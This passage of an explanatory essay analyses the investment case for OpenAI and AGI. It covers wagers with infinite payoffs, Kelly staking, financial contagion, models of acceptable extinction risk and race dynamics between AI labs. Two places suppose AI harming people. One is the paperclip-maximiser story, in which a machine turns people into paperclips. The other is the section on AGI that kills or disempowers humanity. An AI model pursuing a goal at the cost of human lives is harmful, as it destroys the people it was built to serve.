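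Some changes have reduced the risk to investors. A clause in the original partnership left Microsoft unsure what rights it would keep if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so OpenAI's biggest backer had reason to worry about OpenAI's success. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

Governments may also want a share. In July 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), and Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in a policy paper that April, the company had suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns". The paper also proposed a national wealth fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would distribute its returns to citizens. The Next Web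 (2026) compared the fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

A 5% stake or an ordinary tax would not ruin the bet. But a tax on unusually high AI profits reduces the payoff, V, but not the amount invested, c, since the government collects it only if the investment succeeds. If the state takes half the gain, an investor who stands to receive 100 times her money needs about a 2% chance of success to break even, instead of 1%.

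Investors should become more doubtful about being paid as the promised payoff grows, much as Bostrom's Pascal did when the mugger raised his offer to 20,000 livres. A government that tolerates a very profitable software company may not tolerate one that is about to own most of the economy, and it could tax the company heavily, break it up or take it over. If OpenAI's AGI were so powerful that no government could interfere, shareholders would have a different problem. Their shares are legal claims that depend on courts to enforce them, and a company strong enough to ignore governments could ignore those claims too.

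### What money would buy after AGI

OpenAI's warning about the role of money leaves open whether a dollar would be worth more or less after AGI. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among OpenAI's first investors, told Fortune (2026) that capitalism was about economic efficiency, and asked why anyone would focus on efficiency if "extreme abundance" removed the need for it. If AGI makes food, medicine and housing almost free, a person with $10 billion may not live much better than her neighbours. She could still outbid them for things AGI can't make more of, such as a house on a particular beach.

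Khosla also expects AI to dramatically change how income is divided between labour and capital. If AI can do most jobs, people who depend on wages could become poor while shareholders become rich. A dollar from OpenAI shares would then be worth more to an ordinary worker than a dollar is now, and the shares would act as insurance against losing her job to AI.

Suppose a worker has $100,000 in savings and future earnings worth another $1 million, and her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. The table shows how much utility an extra $100,000 from her shares would add in different worlds.

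| World | Her wealth without the shares | Utility from an extra $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI, and she keeps her job | $1.1 million | 0.087 |
| AGI, and her earnings disappear | $100,000 | 0.69 |
| AGI, and everyone is rich | $10 million | 0.010 |

Compared with a world without AGI, the same payout is worth about eight times as much to her if AGI destroys her earnings, and about a ninth as much if AGI makes everyone rich. So the value of money after AGI could strengthen the case for buying shares or nearly eliminate it, depending on how governments and companies share out the gains. If taxes and a wealth fund spread the gains widely, she receives less from her shares and needs the money less.

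A worker who wants to insure herself against AGI doesn't need a huge stake or an infinite prize, but she does need an investment that pays out if AI takes her job. A share in OpenAI pays nothing if the AI that replaces her is Google's. She would do better to own shares in several AI companies, and perhaps some land.

### From AGI to a payment

The earlier example multiplied three probabilities to get 5%, but it left out several of these obstacles. The calculation below includes them all. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and readers can replace any of them. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened. One column is for a world where several companies could share the market for AGI, and the other is for a world where a single company takes everything.

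| Step (illustrative probabilities) | Several companies share the market | One company takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within 15 years | 60% | 60% |
| OpenAI has not run out of money by then | 70% | 70% |
| OpenAI is among the winners, or is the only one | 70% | 30% |
| Competition leaves it with large profits | 40% | 100% |
| Governments and OpenAI's board leave most of the gains to shareholders | 80% | 30% |
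| This investor still holds her shares and can collect | 90% | 90% |
| **This investor receives a large payoff** | **8.5%** | **3.4%** |

Multiplying down each column gives the investor's chance of a large payoff from AGI. For a shared market, 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 is about 0.085. AGI has a 60% chance in both worlds, but the chance of a large payoff is about a seventh of that in a shared market and about a seventeenth with a single winner. The single winner's prize would be far bigger, but OpenAI is less likely to win it and shareholders are less likely to keep it. Dilution and taxes belong in V rather than among the steps because they usually reduce the payoff without preventing it.

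The probabilities are conditional, and this affects the estimates. Suppose OpenAI has only a 50% chance of lasting 15 years. It could still have a 70% chance of surviving until AGI arrives, because AGI might come in year three, and because investors will be more willing to lend to a company that seems close to it. Entering 50% in the second row would then be too pessimistic.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities also makes almost any outcome look unlikely. Six steps with a 90% chance each come to 53%, and at 70% each they come to 12%, so a critic who lowers every estimate a little out of caution ends up with a final figure that is far too low. A defender can add ways investors could profit that the table leaves out. A richer company could buy OpenAI at a good price, or OpenAI could make plenty of money from software without ever building AGI.

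The investor could also sell her shares before anyone knows whether AGI is coming. She would then need only good news in the first few years and a buyer who thinks the remaining steps are likely.

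## Whether the losses are finite, and who bears them

An investor who plans to sell early could lose all her money if every other shareholder has the same plan and the price collapses. The wager's third premise is that this loss is finite. That is true for anyone who buys shares with her own savings, because creditors can't pursue shareholders for a company's debts. But she may still be unable to afford the loss. Losing $100,000 is a nuisance to someone with $10 million but a disaster for someone with only $100,000. If the second person had also borrowed $100,000 to buy more shares, she would still owe the bank that money.

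### Ruin and the Kelly rule

A gambler is ruined when she has too little money left to place the next bet. If she stakes everything each time, her first loss ruins her, however good the odds are. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed how much to stake instead. Tijms (2024) describes the strategy as staking the same fraction of one's money every time and keeping the rest in reserve. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel, and showed that at fair odds, the fastest rate at which her money can grow equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

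Call that fraction f, the probability of winning p, and the net gain per dollar staked b. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run she wins a proportion p of her bets, so each bet multiplies her wealth, on average over the run, by about

(1 + bf)^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p)

This is largest when

f = p − (1 − p)/b

In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a 1,000-fold return, b is 999, because each $1,000 returned includes the $1 stake, and f is 0.01 − 0.99/999, or about 0.9%. The expected return is ten times the stake, yet a gambler following the rule keeps more than 99% of their wealth out of the bet. This matches the earlier result for logarithmic utility, $900 out of $100,000, because maximising long-run growth and maximising the expected logarithm of wealth are the same calculation.

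| Share of wealth staked each time | Expected wealth after one bet | Long-run change per bet | Wealth left after 100 losses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 108% | +1.4% | 40% |
| 3.6% | 132% | About zero | 2.6% |
| 10% | 190% | −5.7% | 0.003% |
| 100% | 1,000% | Ruin | Nothing |

The chance of losing 100 bets in a row is about 37%. Someone who stakes 10% of her wealth each time almost doubles her expected wealth with every bet, but she will almost certainly go broke. A few people who win several times early pull the average up.

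As the payoff grows, the last part of the formula shrinks towards zero and f rises towards p, so the stake should never exceed the probability of winning. An investor with a 5% chance of getting back 100 times her money should commit about 4% of her wealth.

The rule depends on a good estimate of p. If the investor thinks her chance is 1% and it is really 0.1%, the 1,000-fold bet only breaks even on average and the right stake is zero. AGI will also arrive at most once, so nobody can repeat this bet enough times for the results to approach the average. That weakens the argument from long-run growth, but only slightly for someone who will make other risky investments and needs money for them.

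### Staking the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, rejected this kind of caution when the stakes were human welfare. He was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions by the total welfare they produce. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about welfare, caring only about its expected amount. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt "very strongly" about it.

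Cowen then offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that people wouldn't have colonised the second Earth anyway, but he didn't refuse to play. Cowen asked whether repeating the game would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence", a reference to the coin game with an infinite expected value. Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

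Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so someone who counts only expected value always wants to play again. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. A player who never stops will destroy everything with probability one. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds is always worse, by expected value, than playing one more, so there is no best time to quit. (The Kelly rule would stake 2% of the Earth per round, if anyone could arrange it.)

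Bankman-Fried had a better reason for risk neutrality than an ordinary investor, because the lives on a second Earth may be worth as much as the lives on this one. FTX went bankrupt ten months after the interview, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Losing customers' money that you weren't entitled to use is different from losing a fair bet, so the collapse isn't a clean test of his theory. But in Cowen's game, he was also willing to stake what belonged to other people.

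### Partners, lenders and taxpayers

OpenAI's partners can lose more than they invested. Siegler wrote his essay when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, after it had announced large deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle. He thought Nvidia's investment of up to $100 billion was mainly a way for OpenAI, which was unprofitable, to borrow on Nvidia's credit. Nvidia would give OpenAI cash in exchange for shares, and OpenAI would build data centres and lease Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could then use those chip agreements to borrow more for OpenAI. He also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was discussing guaranteeing some of OpenAI's data-centre loans.

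A guarantee changes the payoff matrix because the investor can lose more than its stake. Suppose a partner buys $10 billion of shares and guarantees $20 billion of loans. If OpenAI fails and the lenders recover half of their money by selling the data centres, the partner loses its $10 billion stake and owes the lenders another $10 billion, a finite loss but twice what it invested.

Siegler thinks these deals paid for themselves at first by raising the partners' share prices, which he calls "vibe investing". He expects the process to work in reverse too. A sign that AGI was coming later than promised might be enough to make investors doubt everyone connected to OpenAI, even if OpenAI didn't collapse. He also thinks the White House might rescue OpenAI to prevent this, and taxpayers would then pay for part of the failed bet. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) complains more generally that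 a few companies take the gains from AI while "outsourcing the downside risks/harms to the broader public".

Ordinary savers become more exposed to losses as AI companies list their shares. According to *One Quadrillion Dollars* (Wolfers and Vanek Smith, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Siegler's essay describes how losses might spread but doesn't estimate their size. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, supports part of this account. It describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that stress has become more likely to spread between parts of the financial system. The Bank expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, as reported in Morningstar's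 *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts those companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of the commitments are leases and guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres, so outsiders struggle to tell who would have to pay if AI revenue disappointed.

The Bank thinks AI companies may be borrowing enough to push up interest rates around the world, which would make loans more expensive for governments and households now, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

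Some evidence also points against a general collapse. In a single week that November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England found limited damage to other markets. It warned that a more severe fall could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, but described the UK banking system as resilient.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in American share prices would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks this probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Half of the wealth that households lost in the 2008 crisis was in housing, which affects spending much more than stock wealth does, and he considers the financing of the AI boom less fragile than that of the housing bubble.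 The Bank's warning about hidden commitments makes his point about financing less reassuring.

His estimate also covers only the drop in consumer spending. The five largest cloud companies will spend about $755 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, according to an estimate cited in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. If they halved this, the cut would be almost twice as large as the drop in consumer spending, though part of it would hit chip makers outside the United States. A serious failure of the AI bet could therefore cause a recession, but a repeat of 2008 is not the likely result.

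A defender can reply that useful infrastructure outlasts the investors who paid for it. Telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but other companies later used the cable to carry cheap internet traffic. AI could leave something similar behind. In *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) interviewed the economist Jared Bernstein, who called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly.

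The reply is weaker for chips than for cable. Fibre in the ground lasts for decades, whereas chips that lose a quarter of their value each year are worth less than a quarter of their price after five years. Buildings, power connections and the knowledge of how to train a model last longer than chips. But these benefits go to later users, who may not be the people whose pensions shrank or who lost their jobs.

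### If AGI arrives and goes badly

So far the losses have come from AGI failing to arrive. It could also arrive and kill or disempower people, and the wager's matrix has no column for this. If AGI going well counts as an infinite gain, a defender needs a reason why its going badly shouldn't count as an infinite loss. For a company deciding whether to build it, the matrix would then be:

| | AGI would go well | AGI would go badly |
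|---|---|---|
| Build it | ∞ | −∞ |
| Do not build it | 0 | 0 |

If both columns have some positive probability, the expected value of building is ∞ − ∞. Mathematicians leave this expression undefined because any finite answer leads to a contradiction. For example, if it were zero, (∞ + 5) − ∞ would also be zero, because adding 5 to infinity leaves it unchanged. But doing the same sum in a different order, as 5 + (∞ − ∞), would give 5.

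If the gains and losses from AGI are both infinite, better odds don't settle whether to build it. With a 99.9% chance of going well and a 0.1% chance of going badly, the expected value of building AGI is still ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Reversing the odds gives the same result, so someone who reasons with infinite payoffs can't recommend for or against building it.

An outside investor has a similar problem even if her purchase doesn't affect whether AGI arrives. A catastrophe that would happen anyway appears in both rows of her matrix and cancels out if the numbers are finite, but she can't subtract one row from the other if they are infinite.

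Bankman-Fried, who was willing to consider betting the Earth on a 51% chance of winning, told Cowen that expected value stops working well when infinities are involved. As far as he knew, nobody had thought about the problem and "come away feeling good about where they ended". Cowen replied that the philosopher Derek Parfit had told him much the same. Bankman-Fried did not think this was a reason to ignore infinite outcomes, which he called "a relevant unknown".

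Finite numbers make the comparison possible again. Guilford's Reuters Breakingviews column *OpenAI's value on human destruction short circuits* applied them to the story of the paperclip maximiser in September 2024, when OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $150 billion. In the story, a company builds a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Guilford suggested that "a single-minded capitalist" could rationally accept such a risk if the profits were large enough.

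OpenAI was then considering whether to remove its cap on returns. Guilford calculated that a 100-fold return from $150 billion would make the company worth $15 trillion. If its AI replaced the value of all 330 million Americans, that would be about $45,000 per person. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $11 million, based on how much money people will give up to avoid small risks of death. Guilford took the gap between the two figures as a sign that the AI market could be worth quadrillions.

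The gap seems to be better evidence of how much people stand to lose. At $11 million each, American lives are worth about $3.6 quadrillion, or 240 times the $15 trillion. Even the whole $15 trillion would compensate Americans for at most about a 0.4% risk of extinction. Guilford himself doubted that investors would ever collect, because regulators and the security services would step in if a machine really threatened everyone.

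### Jones's estimates of acceptable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose these numbers for illustration.

Whether people should run the AI, and for how long, depends on how much they value being alive. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption of about $40,000. If running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of dying, another year brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. The gain is larger, so people should continue. But as they get richer, they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss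 then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss starts at 12%, so they should never turn the AI on.

How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit. If γ is 2 or 3, extra consumption loses its value faster, and utility approaches a ceiling.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
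|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years. (An investor with γ at 2 would also stake only about 0.2% of her wealth on the 1,000-fold long shot, compared with 0.9% under the Kelly rule.)

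In Jones's second model, people face a single risk, when they first switch on the AI. He calculates the largest risk worth taking and includes a case where AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| What AI delivers if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and lifespans double | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

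At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones's model thus reaches Pascal's conclusion, which he finds unappealing. At γ = 2 the conclusion no longer holds. If death counts as 0, an average American's life today has a utility of 6 in the model, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Infinite consumption would add only 1, so it is worth the risk only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also bring people gradually closer to that ceiling, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

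Infinite wealth doesn't have to mean an infinite payoff. An investor whose utility has a ceiling can believe that AGI would make her infinitely rich and still refuse to take a one in ten chance of dying to get it.

In Jones's model everyone shares the growth, but shareholders would gain more from AGI than other people while facing the same risk of death. Their larger gains give them little reason to accept a larger risk, because the 7.1% limit already assumes infinite consumption. Wealthy shareholders should accept a smaller risk. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 3.6% for a person who consumes twice the American average and 14% for one who consumes half of it. Poor people have the most to gain from the gamble, but few of them own shares in OpenAI.

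Longer lives change the results because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The value of extra consumption diminishes much faster than the value of extra years. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction would destroy more of what matters. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

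In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. A ceiling on the value of consumption wouldn't stop them, because they would measure value by the number of happy minds instead. They would be playing Bankman-Fried's game, with other people's lives at stake.

Jones doesn't claim his numbers settle whether to build advanced AI. His models leave out the option of waiting until research makes it safer. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse because there would be no future generations. Both omissions make the acceptable risks look higher than they should.

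### Accepting a lost investment

The economist Justin Wolfers thinks that trillions of dollars in investor losses have "too few zeros" to decide whether to slow AI down for safety. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers 2026), his producer asks whether slowing down would mean being willing to lose the bet that so much of the American economy now depends on. Wolfers answers that people should get "a little more comfortable with losing that bet". He estimates that all the money invested in AI comes to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible benefits and harms run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

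To show how to reach a quadrillion dollars, Wolfers and Vanek Smith suppose that AI permanently raises American productivity by 50%, which adds $15 trillion a year. Valued like a bond that pays 5% interest, this income is worth $300 trillion. Including the rest of the world brings the total to about a quadrillion.

Wolfers uses the enormous payoff as a reason to write off the stake, whereas Altman's wager uses it as a reason to invest. His argument also depends on a probability. A slowdown that cost investors $4 trillion would have to lower the chance of losing a quadrillion dollars by at least 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, assuming it had no other effects.

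Delay also postpones AI's benefits, a cost that Wolfers doesn't count here and that is much larger than the investors' loss. At a 5% interest rate, receiving a quadrillion dollars' worth of benefits a year late costs about $48 trillion. To be worth that, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points. But a catastrophe would also kill people, and counting American lives, valued at $3.6 quadrillion, lowers the required reduction to about one percentage point. Counting everyone else would lower it further. So Wolfers is probably right that investors' losses shouldn't decide the question, but whether a pause is worth its cost depends on how much safer it would make AI.

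Investors have no reason to share Wolfers's indifference to their money. He also expects an unregulated market to give most of the gains from AI to the owners of whatever remains scarce, so he is often asking the people who stand to gain most from pressing ahead with AI to accept the loss. A company that slowed down alone would bear the whole loss, and it might not make anyone much safer if its rivals kept going.

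## Why companies say that not investing is the greater risk

Executives who defend their AI spending often talk more about what they would lose if they stayed out and a rival succeeded than about what they hope to gain. In this defensive version of the wager, a company that doesn't invest risks a large loss instead of breaking even, so spending can look prudent even to people who doubt it will be profitable.

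### What executives have said

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave the best-known version of this argument in July 2024. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), a Barclays analyst asks whether the industry might be overbuilding by the following year, and what return Pichai expects. Pichai gives no figure for the return, but answers that "for us here" investing too little is a "dramatically greater" risk than investing too much.

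The words "for us here" matter because his reason was specific to Alphabet. If it built too much, he said, the equipment would have a long useful life and the company could use it across its other businesses. He did not mention AGI or an unlimited payoff. He was also defending much smaller sums than Alphabet spends now. Its capital spending was $13 billion that quarter and $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The claim about long useful lives now looks weaker. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) points out that Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

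The remark that Gavin Baker attributed to Larry Page, about going bankrupt rather than losing the race, is more extreme and much less well documented. In the passage that Not Boring quoted, Baker said that Page had "evidently" said this "many times" inside Google, but he didn't say who had told him. A later Ground News item, *Ultimately, the People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution*, presents the remark as something Page "has now said", as if he had made it publicly.

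In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", according to Dave Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*. He gave the example of a company that builds on the assumption that superintelligence will take five years when it is possible in three.

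Altman made a stronger claim that November, writing in a post quoted by CIOL (2025) that too little computing power was a "more significant and more likely" risk to OpenAI than too much. As evidence, he said that OpenAI was already limiting customers' use of its products and delaying new features. This shows a shortage in 2025, but the commitments he was defending, about $1.4 trillion, covered eight years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since suggested that the company with the most computing power will eventually win if models keep improving fast and roughly in step with one another, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

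Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about buying too much. In a February 2026 interview quoted by Dubach, he imagined buying enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and then earning $800 billion. He said there was "no hedge on Earth" that could save him from bankruptcy in that case. Alphabet could survive such a mistake more easily because it has other income.

### A race between two companies

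A simple game shows how competition can make companies spend money they would all prefer to keep. Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, each expect $100 billion in profit over the next decade from their existing customers. Each can spend $50 billion on AI data centres or hold back. If only one spends, it takes customers worth $80 billion from the other. If both spend, neither gains customers, and each is $50 billion worse off than if both had held back. The table shows profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

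| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 100, 100 | 20, 130 |
| A invests | 130, 20 | 50, 50 |

If B holds back, A ends up with $130 billion by investing and $100 billion by holding back. If B invests, A ends up with $50 billion by investing and $20 billion by holding back. A does better by investing in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both invest and end up with $50 billion each, though they would have had $100 billion each if both had held back. Even if they agreed to hold back, either could gain $30 billion by breaking the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

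David Cahn describes a real race of this kind in Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay circulating by July 2024. He asks the reader to imagine controlling the world's only AI company and being certain that AI will be as transformational as the internet. Cahn thinks such an owner would wait for some revenue, see how well the cooling systems worked, and avoid committing to several years of construction at once, because data centres have to change as models do.

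Cahn attributes the hurry to competition between Microsoft, Amazon and Google rather than to a belief in AI's potential. In his account, they are defending a cloud market that was then worth $250 billion, and whenever one of them spends more, the others have a reason to match it. Land, power and labour are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to rivals. He also suggests that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational" as a defence, since only companies that can survive large write-offs can then afford to compete. In a later essay, *The Greatest Strategy Game in the History of the World*, Cahn describes the race as "all out offense".

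Cahn's essay contains no payoffs, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Suppose a company that holds back while its rival invests keeps $60 billion instead of $20 billion, perhaps because it can buy better chips two years later and win back some customers. All the other numbers stay the same. A should still invest if B holds back, but if B invests, A now does better by waiting, because 60 is more than 50. Investing is no longer the best reply to everything B might do, so A has to estimate what B will do. If q is the probability that B invests, A's expected profits are:

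- Invest: (q × 50) + ((1 − q) × 130) = 130 − 80q
- Hold back: (q × 60) + ((1 − q) × 100) = 100 − 40q

These are equal when q is 75%. If B is more likely than that to invest, A should hold back, so rivals' spending is now a reason not to spend.

The original numbers may also be too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that AI only moves customers from one company to another. If AI brought each company more than $50 billion in new profit when both invested, both would be better off than if neither had, and there would be no dilemma. Some evidence suggests that AI is bringing in new profit. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%, according to Gerut.

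Companies can also share a mistaken belief about the payoffs. Dubach gives the example of the telecoms boom of the 1990s, when companies laid cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year, and by 2001 only 5% of the installed fibre was in use. Each company might have been responding sensibly to its rivals, given what it believed, but competition did not correct the belief.

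### Dominance, expected value and regret

Statements such as Pichai's and Zuckerberg's are hard to assess partly because "the risk is greater" could mean either that the loss would be larger or that it would be larger when weighted by its probability. The table sets out Zuckerberg's example as a matrix of losses, assuming that building too early wastes $200 billion and that building too late costs $1 trillion, which is an invented figure. Losses are in billions of dollars, compared with the best choice in each column.

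| | Superintelligence is possible in three years | It takes five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 0 | −200 |
| Build slowly | −1,000 | 0 |

Neither choice dominates, because each is better in one column. Zuckerberg therefore has to estimate probabilities before deciding whether to invest, unlike A in the original two-company game.

To maximise expected value, he should build fast if the probability of the three-year scenario is above one in six. At one in ten, he should build slowly, because the expected loss is $100 billion, compared with $180 billion for building fast. This is true even though the worst possible loss from building slowly is five times as large as the worst from building fast.

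Someone who wants to minimise their worst regret ignores these probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same scenario. The worst regret is $200 billion from building fast and $1 trillion from building slowly, so this person builds fast whether the probability of the three-year scenario is 90% or one in a million. This resembles Pascal's result but doesn't require an infinite payoff.

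The rule ignores probabilities, so anyone who can think of a worse disaster can reverse the decision. This is a serious weakness when the scenarios are speculative. For example, a third column could show an accident that costs $2 trillion and happens only if the person builds fast. Building fast would then have the larger worst regret, so under the rule the same person should build slowly. This holds even if the accident has a probability of one in a billion, which would give it an expected cost of only $2,000.

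Minimising regret is more reasonable when nobody has any idea of the probabilities, or when a loss would be too large for the company to recover from. But companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars have estimates of demand and should use them. Altman's claim at least has the right form, because if having too little computing power is both more costly and more likely than having too much, its expected cost is also greater.

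### Why the argument does not carry over to OpenAI's shareholders

A company can be right to invest even if its shareholders lose money. In the original game, A invests because it would otherwise be left with $20 billion, but it still ends up with only $50 billion. Anyone who bought the whole company for $100 billion before the race has lost half their money, while a buyer who paid $40 billion has made a profit. The game shows that A's managers should invest, but whether an outsider should buy the company also depends on the price.

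A person with no OpenAI shares doesn't have the managers' defensive motive either. When B invests, A protects $80 billion of business it already owns by investing too. She owns none of OpenAI's business, so she loses none of it by staying out. OpenAI's managers have customers to protect and may be right to keep spending, but that doesn't give her a reason to pay for it. She can also wait. Land and electricity may run out, but OpenAI's shares probably won't, since the company has struggled to sell as many as it wanted. If she waits, she may have to pay more for them after good news.

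Alphabet can also absorb losses that OpenAI can't. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). That is nearly as much as OpenAI expects to burn in the whole year. If AI disappoints, Alphabet still has Search and YouTube, whereas OpenAI would have to find a buyer for its spare computing power. (Altman does plan to sell some of it to other companies.)

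Even Alphabet's operating cash flow no longer covers its capital spending, which was 121% of that cash flow that quarter. It also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In June, it had already announced that it was raising $84.8 billion in equity. Its shares fell by almost 13% in a day when it published the results, erasing more than $500 billion in market value. Disappointing advertising revenue caused some of the fall, so not all of it reflects investors' views of the AI spending.

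If Page would accept bankruptcy, most of the money he would lose belongs to other people. Baker made the remark while explaining that founders control these companies through special voting rights or other influence. That should worry an outside shareholder, who mainly wants a return. Altman wrote in his November 2025 post that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail", and other companies would carry on serving customers. Letting OpenAI fail may be good policy for the economy, but its shareholders would lose their money.

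### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next model is evidence against the claim that no company can wait. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones.

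*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who considers six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the rate METR measured on software tasks, the length of task a model can handle grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic could lose its narrow lead over OpenAI and Google in that time. Pausing for that long would be reckless if a one-day lead decided everything, as some of OpenAI's staff seemed to believe, but Amodei apparently expects Anthropic to survive falling behind for a while.

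Amodei wants other companies to slow down too, perhaps because, as in the two-company game, both benefit from holding back together but a company that holds back alone does worse. If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating once the other cheats. With the original numbers, cheating gains a company $30 billion once and then costs it $50 billion in every later round, so restraint can last if each round has at least a 37.5% chance of being followed by another. The threat won't deter a company that expects to win the race for good in this round, because it doesn't expect to face any later rounds.

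Anthropic's example shows that a leading company can choose to delay a training run by six weeks, though by early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would do the same. Altman and Zuckerberg were arguing against something closer to going a year without building new data centres, which would be a much bigger risk.

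## The calculation with finite numbers

An outside investor in OpenAI chooses only whether to buy shares at the price offered. Once she puts a finite value on the payoff from AGI, she can make that choice with ordinary arithmetic.

### The break-even condition

Suppose she buys shares today and holds them for T years. Let P be today's price for the whole company, r the yearly return she requires, and s the fraction of her stake left after dilution. Call OpenAI's future value A if the payoff from AGI reaches its shareholders and N if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of A. (This p covers every conditional step from AGI to a payment, so it is lower than the probability of AGI.) She breaks even when

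s × (p × A + (1 − p) × N) = P × (1 + r)^T

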